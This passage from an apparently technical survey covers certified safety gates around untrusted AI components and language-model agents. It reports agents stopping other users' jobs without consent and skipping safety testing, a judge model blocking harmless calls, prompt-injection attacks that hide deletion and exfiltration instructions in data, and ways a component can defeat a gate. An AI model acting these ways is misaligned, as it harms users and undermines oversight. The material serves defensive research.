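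If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40. After 50 proposals, it is 0.92. This is an everyday version of a counterexample by Wan and colleagues. Each test has the promised error rate, and the component only has to try again after a refusal, without bad intent or any knowledge of the sensors. People normally run planners and language models that generate many candidates this way.

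The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If fog fools all the sensors at once, 50 tries are no worse than one. If nothing is known about the relation, the worst case for k tries is k times 5%, which reaches 100% at 20 tries. Real checks fall in between. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Another judge will therefore often make the same mistake about the same answer, but a component that submits a different wrong answer gets a new chance to pass.

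### Certifying the whole set

The gate can solve this problem by deciding, before it considers any proposal, which set of actions it would admit, and by limiting the chance that this set contains even one nonviable action. Wan and colleagues call this *setwise soundness*. If the set contains only viable actions, the component can make any number of proposals and choose among them in any way without getting a nonviable action admitted.

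For the robot, a simple approach is to lower each test's allowed error rate from 5% to 0.1%. Across 50 tests, the chance that any blocked corridor ends up in the set is then at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, however the errors are related.

Tightening the test leads to more refusals. For normally distributed noise, Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, calculate that a test can keep wrongful admissions and wrongful refusals at 5% each only if safe and unsafe states are at least 3.29 standard errors apart. If the robot's sensors only just achieve this separation, the tightened test refuses a clear corridor 42% of the time instead of 5%. Returning the refusal rate to 5% requires about twice as many readings per corridor.

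Statisticians met the same problem earlier. A researcher who tries many regression models and reports the most striking one cannot use ordinary confidence intervals, which assume that the model was fixed in advance. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) widens the intervals until they cover every coefficient in every possible submodel at once. These intervals are valid however the researcher chose the model, even by hunch, but they are wider than most selection methods require. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) narrows them by covering only the questions that the data could plausibly have led to, which requires knowing how the selection works. Nobody knows how an untrusted component selects its outputs, so a gate's guarantee has to cover every output the component could select.

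### The theorem and its proof

Wan and colleagues allow the component to be as dangerous as possible. It may see the true state of the system, all the sensor noise so far and the certified set itself, and it may coordinate its proposals over time. For a single decision they prove:

*The highest chance, over all components, of executing a nonviable proposal equals the chance that the certified set contains a nonviable action.*

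The proof has two halves:

1. No component can exceed that chance. The system executes a proposal only if it is in the certified set, so if the executed proposal is nonviable, the set contained a nonviable action.
2. Some component reaches it. This component compares the set with the true state and, whenever the set contains a nonviable action, proposes that action.

Setwise soundness is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a limit on nonviable actions that holds for every component. The robot's original gate also defines a set: all the corridors whose readings look clear. That set contains at least one blocked corridor with probability 0.92. The 5% figure is the probability of a different event.

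The condition is necessary to keep the gate from admitting nonviable actions, but admitting one does not always lead to an accident. A car that keeps its speed when it is 49 m from an obstacle can no longer count on stopping in time, but it will not crash if the obstacle moves away.

### What each premise does

Getting from a single decision to the safety of a whole task takes three premises.

The first premise is that the component can reach the motors only through the gate. The system executes a proposal if it is in the certified set and otherwise engages the fallback. If the component could write to the motors directly 1% of the time, the chance of a nonviable action would be at least 1% times the rate at which it picks such actions when it bypasses the gate, which could be as high as 100%. Improving the gate would not reduce this risk. The premise also assumes a single gate. Wan and colleagues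 warn that with several gates on separate channels, the risk calculation would have to be redone.

The fallback also needs a certificate in advance. Engineers must show that, with probability at least 1 − η, the system avoids forbidden states as long as each step either executes a viable action or hands over to the fallback while every earlier certified set was sound. Without this certificate, refusing an action does not guarantee safety. For example, if a car's brakes have failed, refusing "keep speed" does not stop the car. The condition on earlier sets matters because a single unsound set may already have let the system enter a state from which the fallback cannot recover.

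The limit η has to hold for every component, because the component influences where the fallback takes over. Suppose a fallback fails 0.1% of the time on ordinary roads and 5% on steep hills. If the gate admits hilly routes, a component can drive to a hill and propose inadmissible actions there, which makes the fallback take over. The failure rate that matters is then 5%, even if test drives almost never included a hill.

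Finally, the certified set must be sound whatever the component outputs. The gate can still use that output harmlessly, for example by keeping only the certified actions that the component also suggested, which can only shrink the set. Wan and colleagues contrast this with a gate that skips its check when the component reports high confidence. If the component always reports maximum confidence, the gate always skips its check, and no error level below 100% can be guaranteed. A component that has merely become overconfident after retraining has much the same effect.

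*Certified Control* (2021), a design for self-driving cars, makes better use of the main controller's information by requiring it to attach evidence that its proposed action is safe. A small trusted monitor checks the evidence, and the car takes the action only if the evidence passes. Authentication prevents the controller from altering the sensor data it passes on.

Under this last premise, engineers also cannot rely on error rates they measured with a different component. Iyengar tested programs that 17 language models wrote for a standard set of coding problems, using more tests than the original set to find the faulty ones. The original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Swapping in a better model can thus multiply the error rate of an unchanged gate by about 20. Engineers could remeasure the rate after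 each swap, but the gate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Installing the gate can change what the component proposes. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. When a gate refuses a proposal, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish them.

A learned estimate of safety fails as a gate for a related reason. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate that can be off by ε may admit an unsafe action less than ε beyond the limit. Adding a margin of ε would fix this only if someone can show that the error stays below ε for every action a component might propose.

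### Swapping the component in practice

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, tested this kind of independence. Their filter lists in advance the actions allowed in each state of a small simulated file system. They built it from the logs of one scripted program, then ran seven controllers behind it without refitting it: that program, and three language models at two settings each. In some episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete records and email them out.

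Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of episodes ended in an unsafe state, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did, which puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. Task success still depended on the controller. The scripted program succeeded in 99% of its episodes, while the smallest model, at one setting, began every episode with a forbidden call and halted safely without finishing the task.

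*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar result for a gate on simulated banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one undefended model and 44.1% of the time against an unrelated one, but none succeeded against either model with the gate in place.

Such tests cover only the components somebody tried, so the general claim depends on the proof. Baheri and Wei's proof assumes that a halt command is always available and safe, and that the recorded facts about a state, together with the action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. Their certificate still holds if the model changes, but not if the tools, the permissions or the definition of harm change.

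### Adding up risk over a task

A gate can rarely measure the exact state of the system. The gate that Wan and colleagues propose keeps a set of all the states the system might be in, and admits only actions that are viable in every one of them. The car from the last section, travelling at 20 m/s, may keep its speed for another half second only if the gap to the wall is at least 50 m. If the rangefinder places the gap between 51 and 55 m, the gate admits "keep speed". If it places the gap between 48 and 52 m, the gate blocks that action, even though the true gap may be 52 m.

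Over a task of T steps, the chance of ever entering a forbidden state is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

- Γ is the chance that, at any time during the task, the true state lies outside the gate's set of possible states.
- εₜ is the chance that the computation at step t admits an action that is not viable in all of those states.
- η is the chance that the design-time certificate fails, for example because the fallback does.

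If none of these things happens, every executed proposal is viable and every handover to the fallback follows sound decisions, so the system stays safe. The chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. No term in that sum refers to the component, so the bound holds even if engineers replace the component halfway through the task.

The middle term can make the bound useless on long tasks. If each step's computation has a 0.1% chance of error, the terms add up to 100% after 1,000 steps. Ray gives the exact figure for when errors are independent and every proposal is a violation, which here is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Keeping this term to 1% over 1,000 steps requires an error chance of 0.001% per step, and confirming a rate that low takes about 300,000 trials without an error. Ray notes that calibrating the gate on whole episodes avoids dividing the allowance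 among steps. But that method assumes that new episodes are statistically similar to the ones used for calibration, and a new component can change that.

Wan and colleagues recommend removing the εₜ term. If the gate calculates exactly whether an action is viable in every possible state, each εₜ is zero. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the bound is then 1.1%. All of the gate's remaining statistical risk comes from estimating the state.

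That estimate is easy to get wrong. If a gate tracks 13 quantities with a separate 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time. The intervals also have to hold together throughout the task, because with a separate guarantee for each moment, the bound on failure is again a sum over steps. Γ, like η, has to hold for every component. A firm physical limit on sensor noise satisfies this automatically, but intervals calibrated on one controller's runs may fail when another controller takes the system into unfamiliar states.

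### When two situations look alike

A gate cannot be both safe and useful if it cannot distinguish situations where an action is safe from those where it is not. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 70 m from the wall. On a dry road it can brake at 5 m/s² and needs 40 m to stop, so it can safely keep its speed for another half second. On a wet road it can brake at only 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 m. Another half second at 20 m/s would leave it only 60 m, so it cannot safely keep its speed.

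Let α be the chance that the gate admits "keep speed" on the wet road, and β the chance that it refuses it on the dry one. Let δ measure how different the two roads look to the gate: it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event the gate can observe. It is 0 if the roads look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

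The gate admits the action with probability 1 − β on the dry road and α on the wet one. Its decision depends only on its observations and its own randomness, so these two probabilities differ by at most δ. Hence 1 − β − α ≤ δ, which is the same inequality.

Suppose a sensor reads "wet" 80% of the time on wet roads and 30% of the time on dry ones. Then δ is 0.5, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50%. A gate that follows the sensor has error rates of 20% and 30%, which add up to exactly that minimum.

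If the operator insists on α = 1%, the inequality requires a β of at least 49%, but the lowest achievable β is much higher. With one reading, the best gate admits the action on a random one in 20 of the "dry" reports, so it refuses the action 96.5% of the time on dry roads. Ray notes that a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives this exact trade-off for any single decision, and that no rule using the same information can do better.

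More information helps. With ten independent readings, a gate that admits the action when at most four are "wet" has an α of 0.6% and a β of 15%. But if the sensor is a camera that cannot detect water at night, δ is 0 no matter how many readings are collected or how they are collected.

Being able to tell two particular situations apart is not always enough to certify that an action is safe, either. Suppose a lift can carry 500 kg and has to take two crates, but the scale can weigh only the first. Repeated weighing can distinguish a pair of 200 kg crates from a pair of 300 kg crates, but it cannot certify that the lift is safe, because the second crate could have any weight. Wan, Du and colleagues prove a general version of this, and show that measurements chosen to distinguish two states can be useless for certifying an action. In one of their examples, the best plan for telling the states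 apart takes every measurement of one quantity, while the best plan for certification splits the measurements 63 to 37 between two quantities.

Wan and colleagues list three ways out when the gate cannot resolve an ambiguity:

- Rule out the dangerous situation at design time. If the operator never lets the car out in the rain and the road has no other source of water, the gate need not consider a wet road.
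- Choose an action that is viable in both situations. Braking at 2 m/s² for half a second leaves the car 60.25 m from the wall, and on a wet road it then needs about 60.2 m to stop. The car can do this without ever finding out whether the road is wet.
- Hand over to the fallback if no proposal is viable in both. Full braking from 70 m stops the car in time on either road.

An operator willing to accept some risk could also let the car keep its speed as long as the risk stays within a fixed budget. If the gate allows no such risk, a poor sensor leads to more refusals and handovers but not more accidents.

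### Comparison with robust online algorithms

The horizon bound has the same logical form as robustness. A robust ski-rental rule keeps its cost within a fixed multiple of the optimum for every season and every forecast, and a sound gate keeps the chance of a violation below a fixed number for every component. Neither bound requires measuring how good the component is, so both still hold if it is replaced.

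A cost ratio and a limit on the chance of a violation bound different things. A cost ratio is undefined when the optimum is zero, as it usually is for harm. A limit on the chance of a violation avoids this problem, but it treats all violations alike, so it does not limit how bad one can be. Like a shield, it also allows a system that never gets anything done.

The ski-rental theorem holds for every possible season, while the gate's bound requires a correct model of how the system moves and how its sensors err. The bound holds whatever the component does, but it can fail if the road is wet and the model doesn't account for that.

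Zhou and colleagues combine both kinds of guarantee. In their system, an untrusted component drafts a plan several steps at a time, such as a schedule for charging a battery. An exact check cuts the draft off before the first step that would break a constraint. The scaffold then executes the longest remaining part whose cost is acceptable according to a separate estimate of future costs. If no part qualifies, a slower trusted solver chooses the next step.

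Every executed step is therefore permitted, whatever the component drafts. Compared with using the solver throughout, the extra cost is at most the sum of a preset tolerance for each accepted part, an allowance for errors in the cost estimate, and any excess from the solver's own repairs. A bad cost estimate can increase the cost but cannot cause a violation, because the safety check doesn't use the estimate.

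A language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when it controlled a simulated battery directly, but never when it ran behind the gate. An attacker with full knowledge of the gate could get every draft rejected, which removed the time savings but caused no violations. The safety and cost guarantees both assume that the solver can find a permitted action in every state the system can reach. The cost guarantee is also relative to the solver used for comparison, so it is weak if that solver is poor.

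## Combining several guaranteed components

The guarantees so far each cover one learned component and the scaffold around it. A data centre might run a learned cache, a learned job scheduler and a learned power manager at the same time, each with its own proof. Zhao and colleagues ask what is needed to combine such proofs into a guarantee for the whole system. They answer with elementary inequalities, which they offer to explain the difficulty, not as a general theory. Each inequality requires facts about how the components are linked, which the separate proofs do not contain.

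### When costs add up

In the simplest case, the system's cost is the sum of its parts' costs, and each part costs at most r times the optimum for its own input. The system then costs at most r times the sum of those separate optima. But that sum may be more than the system as a whole needed to spend, so somebody must also prove that the system's optimum is at least some fraction β of it. Then

system's cost ≤ (r/β) · system's optimum.

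If two parts each have a ratio of 1.5 and β is 0.5, the bound for the system is 3.

A loss of this size can occur even when every prediction is right. Suppose a brother and sister can use the same skis, and he skis only in the mornings and she only in the afternoons. Skis cost 100, and each sibling follows the ski-rental rule with λ = 1/2 and gets a correct forecast of 300 days. As before, each pays 149, for a total of 298. Both are within 1.5 times their own optimum of 100, but they could have shared one pair for 100. Sharing can at most halve the bill, which is why β is 0.5. If both instead get a wrong forecast of 30 days, each pays 299, and the total is 5.98 times the shared optimum.

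Each component's guarantee must also hold for the inputs that the other components create. For example, the randomized rule's expected ratio of 2.53 after a long forecast holds only if the season's length does not depend on the drawn buying day. If another component could read the drawn day and end the season on it, the skier would pay about 8.7 times the optimum on average.

### When one part feeds the next

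In a chain, one part's output becomes the next part's input, and the product of the parts' ratios is not necessarily a bound for the whole chain. Suppose one program decides how to load a delivery van and another plans the deliveries. The loading program always finds the fastest way to load, which takes 20 minutes, so its ratio is 1. The delivery program's ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.5.

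However, the fastest way to load puts the parcels for the first stop behind all the others. Even the best delivery plan for that load takes 160 minutes, while a slower loading would have allowed a 60-minute round. The delivery program may therefore take 240 minutes, four times as long as necessary. The loading program's ratio measures only loading time, which has no fixed relation to how hard the load is to deliver. A loader that took an hour but put the parcels in the right order would have a ratio of 3 without delaying the deliveries.

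The chain needs a limit on each link. Someone must show that, for every load the first program might produce, the best delivery time is at most d times the best loading time. Here d is 8, so the bound is 1.5 × 8 × 20 = 240 minutes. The loading program's ratio does not appear in the bound. In a longer chain the factors multiply, so ten links with a factor of 2 multiply the bound by 1,024, while links with a factor of 1 leave it unchanged.

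Prediction errors can grow in the same way. If every link at most doubles an error and every component adds an error of 1, the total is at most 1 after the first component, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. If every link halves errors instead, the total never reaches 2. For some links, no fixed factor limits how much an error can grow. The naive ski-rental rule rents if the forecast is 99 days and buys if it is 100, so a tiny error near the threshold can reverse the decision.

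Correctness guarantees are easier to chain. Binary search needs a sorted list, and a checked sorting program provides one however badly the unverified sorter inside it behaves. Safety guarantees can interfere with each other if they rely on the same fallback. Ten delivery robots might each be safe because a remote operator can take over, but one operator cannot take over all ten when a network fault stops them at once. Zhao and colleagues list limited fallback capacity among the problems a fuller theory would have to handle.

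### Paying for predictions

Most of the proofs treat predictions as free, although running a large model can cost more than the decision it informs. Zhao and colleagues propose adding a cost κ to the algorithm's total for each call to the model. The optimum needs no model, so q calls raise the algorithm's ratio by κq/OPT.

Suppose a cache handles a million requests and calls a model for each one, at 1% of the cost of a fetch. Together, the calls cost as much as 10,000 fetches. If the optimum is 20,000 fetches, the ratio with perfect predictions is 1.5 at best. If the requests are so regular that the optimum is only 1,000 fetches, the best ratio is 11. When the cost of calls is included, no algorithm that calls the model when predictions are perfect can have a consistency of exactly 1.

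The price of a forecast also affects when to buy it. Drygala, Nagarajan and Svensson (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Costly Predictions*, study ski rental with a forecast that is always right but costs money. Suppose renting costs 1 a day, skis cost 100 and the forecast costs 20. A skier who buys the forecast on the first morning of a 10-day season pays 30 instead of 10. It is better to rent for about 35 days first. The skier then pays about 56 instead of 36 if the season ends just after the forecast, and about 155 instead of 100 if it lasts all winter. Both totals are about 1.55 times the lowest possible cost, compared with a guarantee of 1.99 times without a forecast and 1 with a free one. Their formula implies that a forecast costing more than about half the price of the skis does not improve the guarantee. For caches, Abdel Sadek and Eliáš (2024), in *Algorithms for Caching and MTS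 with Reduced Number of Predictions*, design algorithms that call the predictor less often.

### When decisions change the data

If an algorithm's decisions affect its input, comparing its cost with the optimum for that same input can hide most of the damage. Suppose a call centre uses a program to schedule its replies, and customers who wait too long call again. With prompt replies, the centre would receive 100 calls and spend 100, but slow replies raise the number of calls to 200. A program guaranteed to spend at most 1.5 times the optimum could then spend 300, which is within its bound for 200 calls but three times what the centre needed to spend. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) draws this distinction for its own prediction algorithms, which do well on the data they receive but have no guarantee relative to the data that other decisions would have produced.

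*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of models that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default without the model, and each point by which the group's predicted default rate exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to its actual rate. A model trained on old data predicts 70%, and the resulting interest rates push defaults to 74%. When the bank retrains the model, the prediction rises to 74% and defaults rise to 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%.

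At that point the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, and its score matches the default rate exactly. An accuracy test would not reveal that the model itself causes 5 of the 75 points. A score of 83% would have a smaller squared error, even though only 77% of the group would then default, because exaggerated scores push both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

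The medical version is more worrying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model used to choose treatments can harm a group of patients and still predict well afterwards, because the worse outcomes fit its predictions. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do badly. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the data, and so was useless for making decisions.

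The guarantees in performative prediction concern retraining. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. In the bank example, each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining gap. If a one-point change in the score moved defaults by more than a point, the changes would grow with each retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds outside shifts, such as seasons and new policies, so the model has to track a target that its predictions only partly determine.

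### People and programs that adapt

Sometimes the data change because people deliberately respond to the rule. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a decision-maker publishes a classifier, and the people it judges then spend money or effort to change their features. Suppose a college wants applicants with a true test score of at least 70, and everyone can buy up to 10 extra points through coaching. If it publishes a cutoff of 80, it admits exactly the people it wants. But the college has to know how many points coaching can add. If some applicants can gain 20 points, the cutoff admits people with a true score of 60.

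*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a decision-maker who learns over repeated rounds. It compares the average loss with that of the best single classifier, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that classifier. The call-centre example lacks this comparison. However, the result limits only an average difference, not the ratio to the best sequence of decisions in hindsight, and the best single classifier may itself be poor. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither this work nor performative prediction by itself provides consistency or robustness when decisions change the data.

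A worst-case ratio can still hold when other decision-makers are present, yet be so large that it is nearly worthless. In *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan, 2025), a group of skiers can pool money for a licence that costs B and gives them all free skiing from then on. Each day, every skier pledges some amount, and if the pledges total less than B, everyone rents. A skier who knows nothing about the others' pledges can guarantee a ratio of B + 1 at best, which is 101 when B is 100.

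The skier gets the ratio of 101 by renting on day 1 and pledging the full 100 on day 2. In the worst case, the others pledged 99 on day 1 and nothing afterwards, so a pledge of 1 would have been enough. Pledging 100 on day 1 is worse, because the others might already have covered the whole price. Even a perfect forecast of the skier's own season does not improve the ratio, although a lone skier with that forecast would pay the optimum.

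### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 measured the effect of using several language-model agents for work that one could do. They do not test the inequalities above, because nobody has proved a cost ratio for any of these agents and the results are averages over chosen tasks.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model, usually with about 30 runs per setting.

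With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task did not reliably predict its gap on the other.

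The suggested cause is diffusion of responsibility. Coders finished their own modules, but often no one ran the whole program on real patients or fixed the failures that appeared. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the five models and shrank to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so the figure is not a causal estimate. On the news task, the same adjustment accounted for only 16% of the gap.

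Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. In the van example, this would be an agent responsible for both the loading and the delivery round.

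*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models. The table gives averages for two of the models.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
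|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. A good total score can therefore hide harm to individual users, as could any cost guarantee for a group.

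In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, when they shared only the calendar and patient notes. Stricter booking instructions raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's, so teams do not have to do worse than a single agent.

The fourth task was a group order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before committing in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with an ordinary program that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with this check and 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62% and 30%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference.

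## Gates around language-model agents: designs and results

The theorems on ski rental and caching apply to predictions that are numbers or page names, but a language model produces text. Zhao and colleagues explain that to use one as a predictor, engineers need an interface that converts its text into the type of prediction the theorem requires, and a measure of how wrong that prediction is.

Suppose a language model reads a skier's emails and answers "probably most of the winter", and ordinary code converts that answer to a number of days. The ski-rental rule's robustness bound still applies, but consistency and smoothness now depend on the conversion too. If the code converts "most of the winter" to 30 days, the skier can lose money even when the model's answer was accurate.

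Zhao and colleagues found no work that proves a theorem's premise for a particular language model. The closest case they describe is a family of data-stream algorithms whose proofs assume a predictor that identifies the most frequent items. Researchers tried ChatGPT and Gemini as the predictor, but no experiment can show that either model meets the assumption on every stream. The scaffold also cannot safely set λ from the probability a model assigns to its own text, because a likely sentence may be incorrect.

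Agents act through *tool calls*, such as a request to send an email to a named address. Tool calls are easier to check than free text because each has a name and arguments that ordinary code can inspect. Most gates around agents therefore check tool calls. These gates provide safety guarantees instead of competitive ratios.

### Proof checking

Mathematical proofs are the easiest output to check. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, has a small core program called the *kernel* that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

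However, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for *3-SAT* needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables.

Suppose someone writes the hypothesis in Lean but measures time against the length of the written list in bits instead of the number of variables. Naming one of 1,000 variables takes about 10 bits, so a list that uses them all is at least about 10,000 bits long. Trying all 2^1,000 settings then takes time exponential in about a tenth of the length. With a million variables the fraction is about a twentieth, and it keeps shrinking as variables are added. Trying every setting would therefore refute the misstated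 hypothesis, and Lean would accept the proof.

### Certificates for answers and actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the structured steps around a language model. A certificate is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it and an audit finds no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms and a declared list. The audit matters because Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". Five of the declared assumptions concern things Lean cannot check, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

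Suppose a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommended drug, but the drug's label contradicts one of the tool's claims, that the patient's kidneys work well enough. Koomullil's certificate counts evidence against each claim separately from evidence for it. The gate provably withholds an answer if the total weight of contradicted claims exceeds a limit, but a trained model still determines whether the label contradicts the claim. In a test on questions with planted contradictions, the gate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of them to catch as many contradictions.

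Each proposed action must satisfy stated conditions before and after it runs. In a simulated file system, this gate blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The gate blocked no legitimate deletions, but it fell well short of Koomullil's preregistered target of 95%. It applied its conditions correctly to the remaining third of unsafe actions, but none of those conditions ruled them out. The gate's log showed which conditions were missing.

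### Who writes the rules

*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for engineers to write the rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent tries to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents. AgentSpec enforces the rules deterministically, but their correctness is still assumed.

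Rules loose enough for every task permit too much, and writing new ones for each task takes too long. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent works. An exact solver then compares the old and new rules. If the new ones permit any additional call, they take effect only after approval. For example:

1. A user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a certain email. The first rules permit only a search for that email.
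2. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The model proposes permitting the necessary calls, and this needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes permitting Slack messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the emails contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the model proposes permitting outgoing email. This again needs approval, and the approver can refuse.

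Shi and colleagues prove that without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. They do not prove that the initial set suits the task, and the guarantee offers no protection if the operator automatically approves every request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the data agents read, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

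A language model can also make each decision. *DynaGuard* (2025) trains one to judge whether behaviour complies with a user-supplied policy. Such a judge can interpret free text, but it is itself a learned component, so its verdicts have no proven guarantees.

### From a manual to a shield

Whether a call is allowed often depends on earlier calls. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build a shield from a written manual, such as a company's travel rules:

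1. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic, along with conditions on the arguments of calls.
2. A program turns the temporal logic into a game between the agent and its environment and uses it to find the unsafe calls, as with the shields for learned controllers. It also marks the calls that make progress on unfinished duties.
3. While the agent works, the shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests permitted ones.

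In the running example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. The agent first tries to book a train and then a flight. The shield blocks both and suggests checking the distance, which turns out to be 700 km. The agent then tries to book business class. The shield blocks this too and suggests the same flight in economy, which the agent books.

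The shield also stops the agent from declaring the task finished before it has booked anything. Earlier shields could not enforce a requirement like "the car eventually arrives", because a car that has not arrived yet might still arrive later. Here the agent has to announce that it is done, so the shield can check for a booking then. But the shield cannot make the agent book anything, and in the main experiments it stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls.

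The table shows how often runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the compliance check in four domains of a benchmark by the same researchers. MENTOR gave its advice as text.

| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% |
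| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% |

MENTOR's advantage was smaller for stronger agents. With the larger Qwen3.6, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR on company operations and retail. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 67% of airline runs with or without MENTOR. Anand and colleagues generated AgentSpec's rules with their own translation method, though AgentSpec's generator gave comparable results.

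Much of MENTOR's benefit seems to come from its suggestions. On a similar business-class request, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it suggested no alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight. Progent's rules checked only that the class was economy, business or first, so they allowed the booking. In one airline run, DynaGuard misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

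MENTOR still has language models in its trusted part. One group of them writes the specification, generates test cases from the manual, and revises the specification until it agrees with the test cases. Anand and colleagues describe this as evidence of consistency, not proof. Results depend heavily on which model writes the specification. On company operations, Qwen3-8B passed all three runs on 64% of tasks with a specification by Claude Opus 5, but on 34% with one by Claude Sonnet.

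Another model, the *labeler*, converts the user's request and the tools' text outputs into facts that the shield can use. In the travel example, it records that the user gave no urgent reason. If it wrongly recorded one, the shield could admit a business-class booking that the manual forbids. With GPT-4.1 as labeler, Qwen3-8B passed all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With untuned open models as labelers, it passed all three on only 2% to 7%, far below its results without a shield. A small open model fine-tuned for labeling came close to GPT-4.1-mini.

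Benchmarks need reliable checks too. Anand and colleagues found that another benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check the arguments of tool calls. On its patient-registration tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3-8B runs scored as successful had registered a patient with details that did not match the agent's own lookups.

### Tracking where data came from

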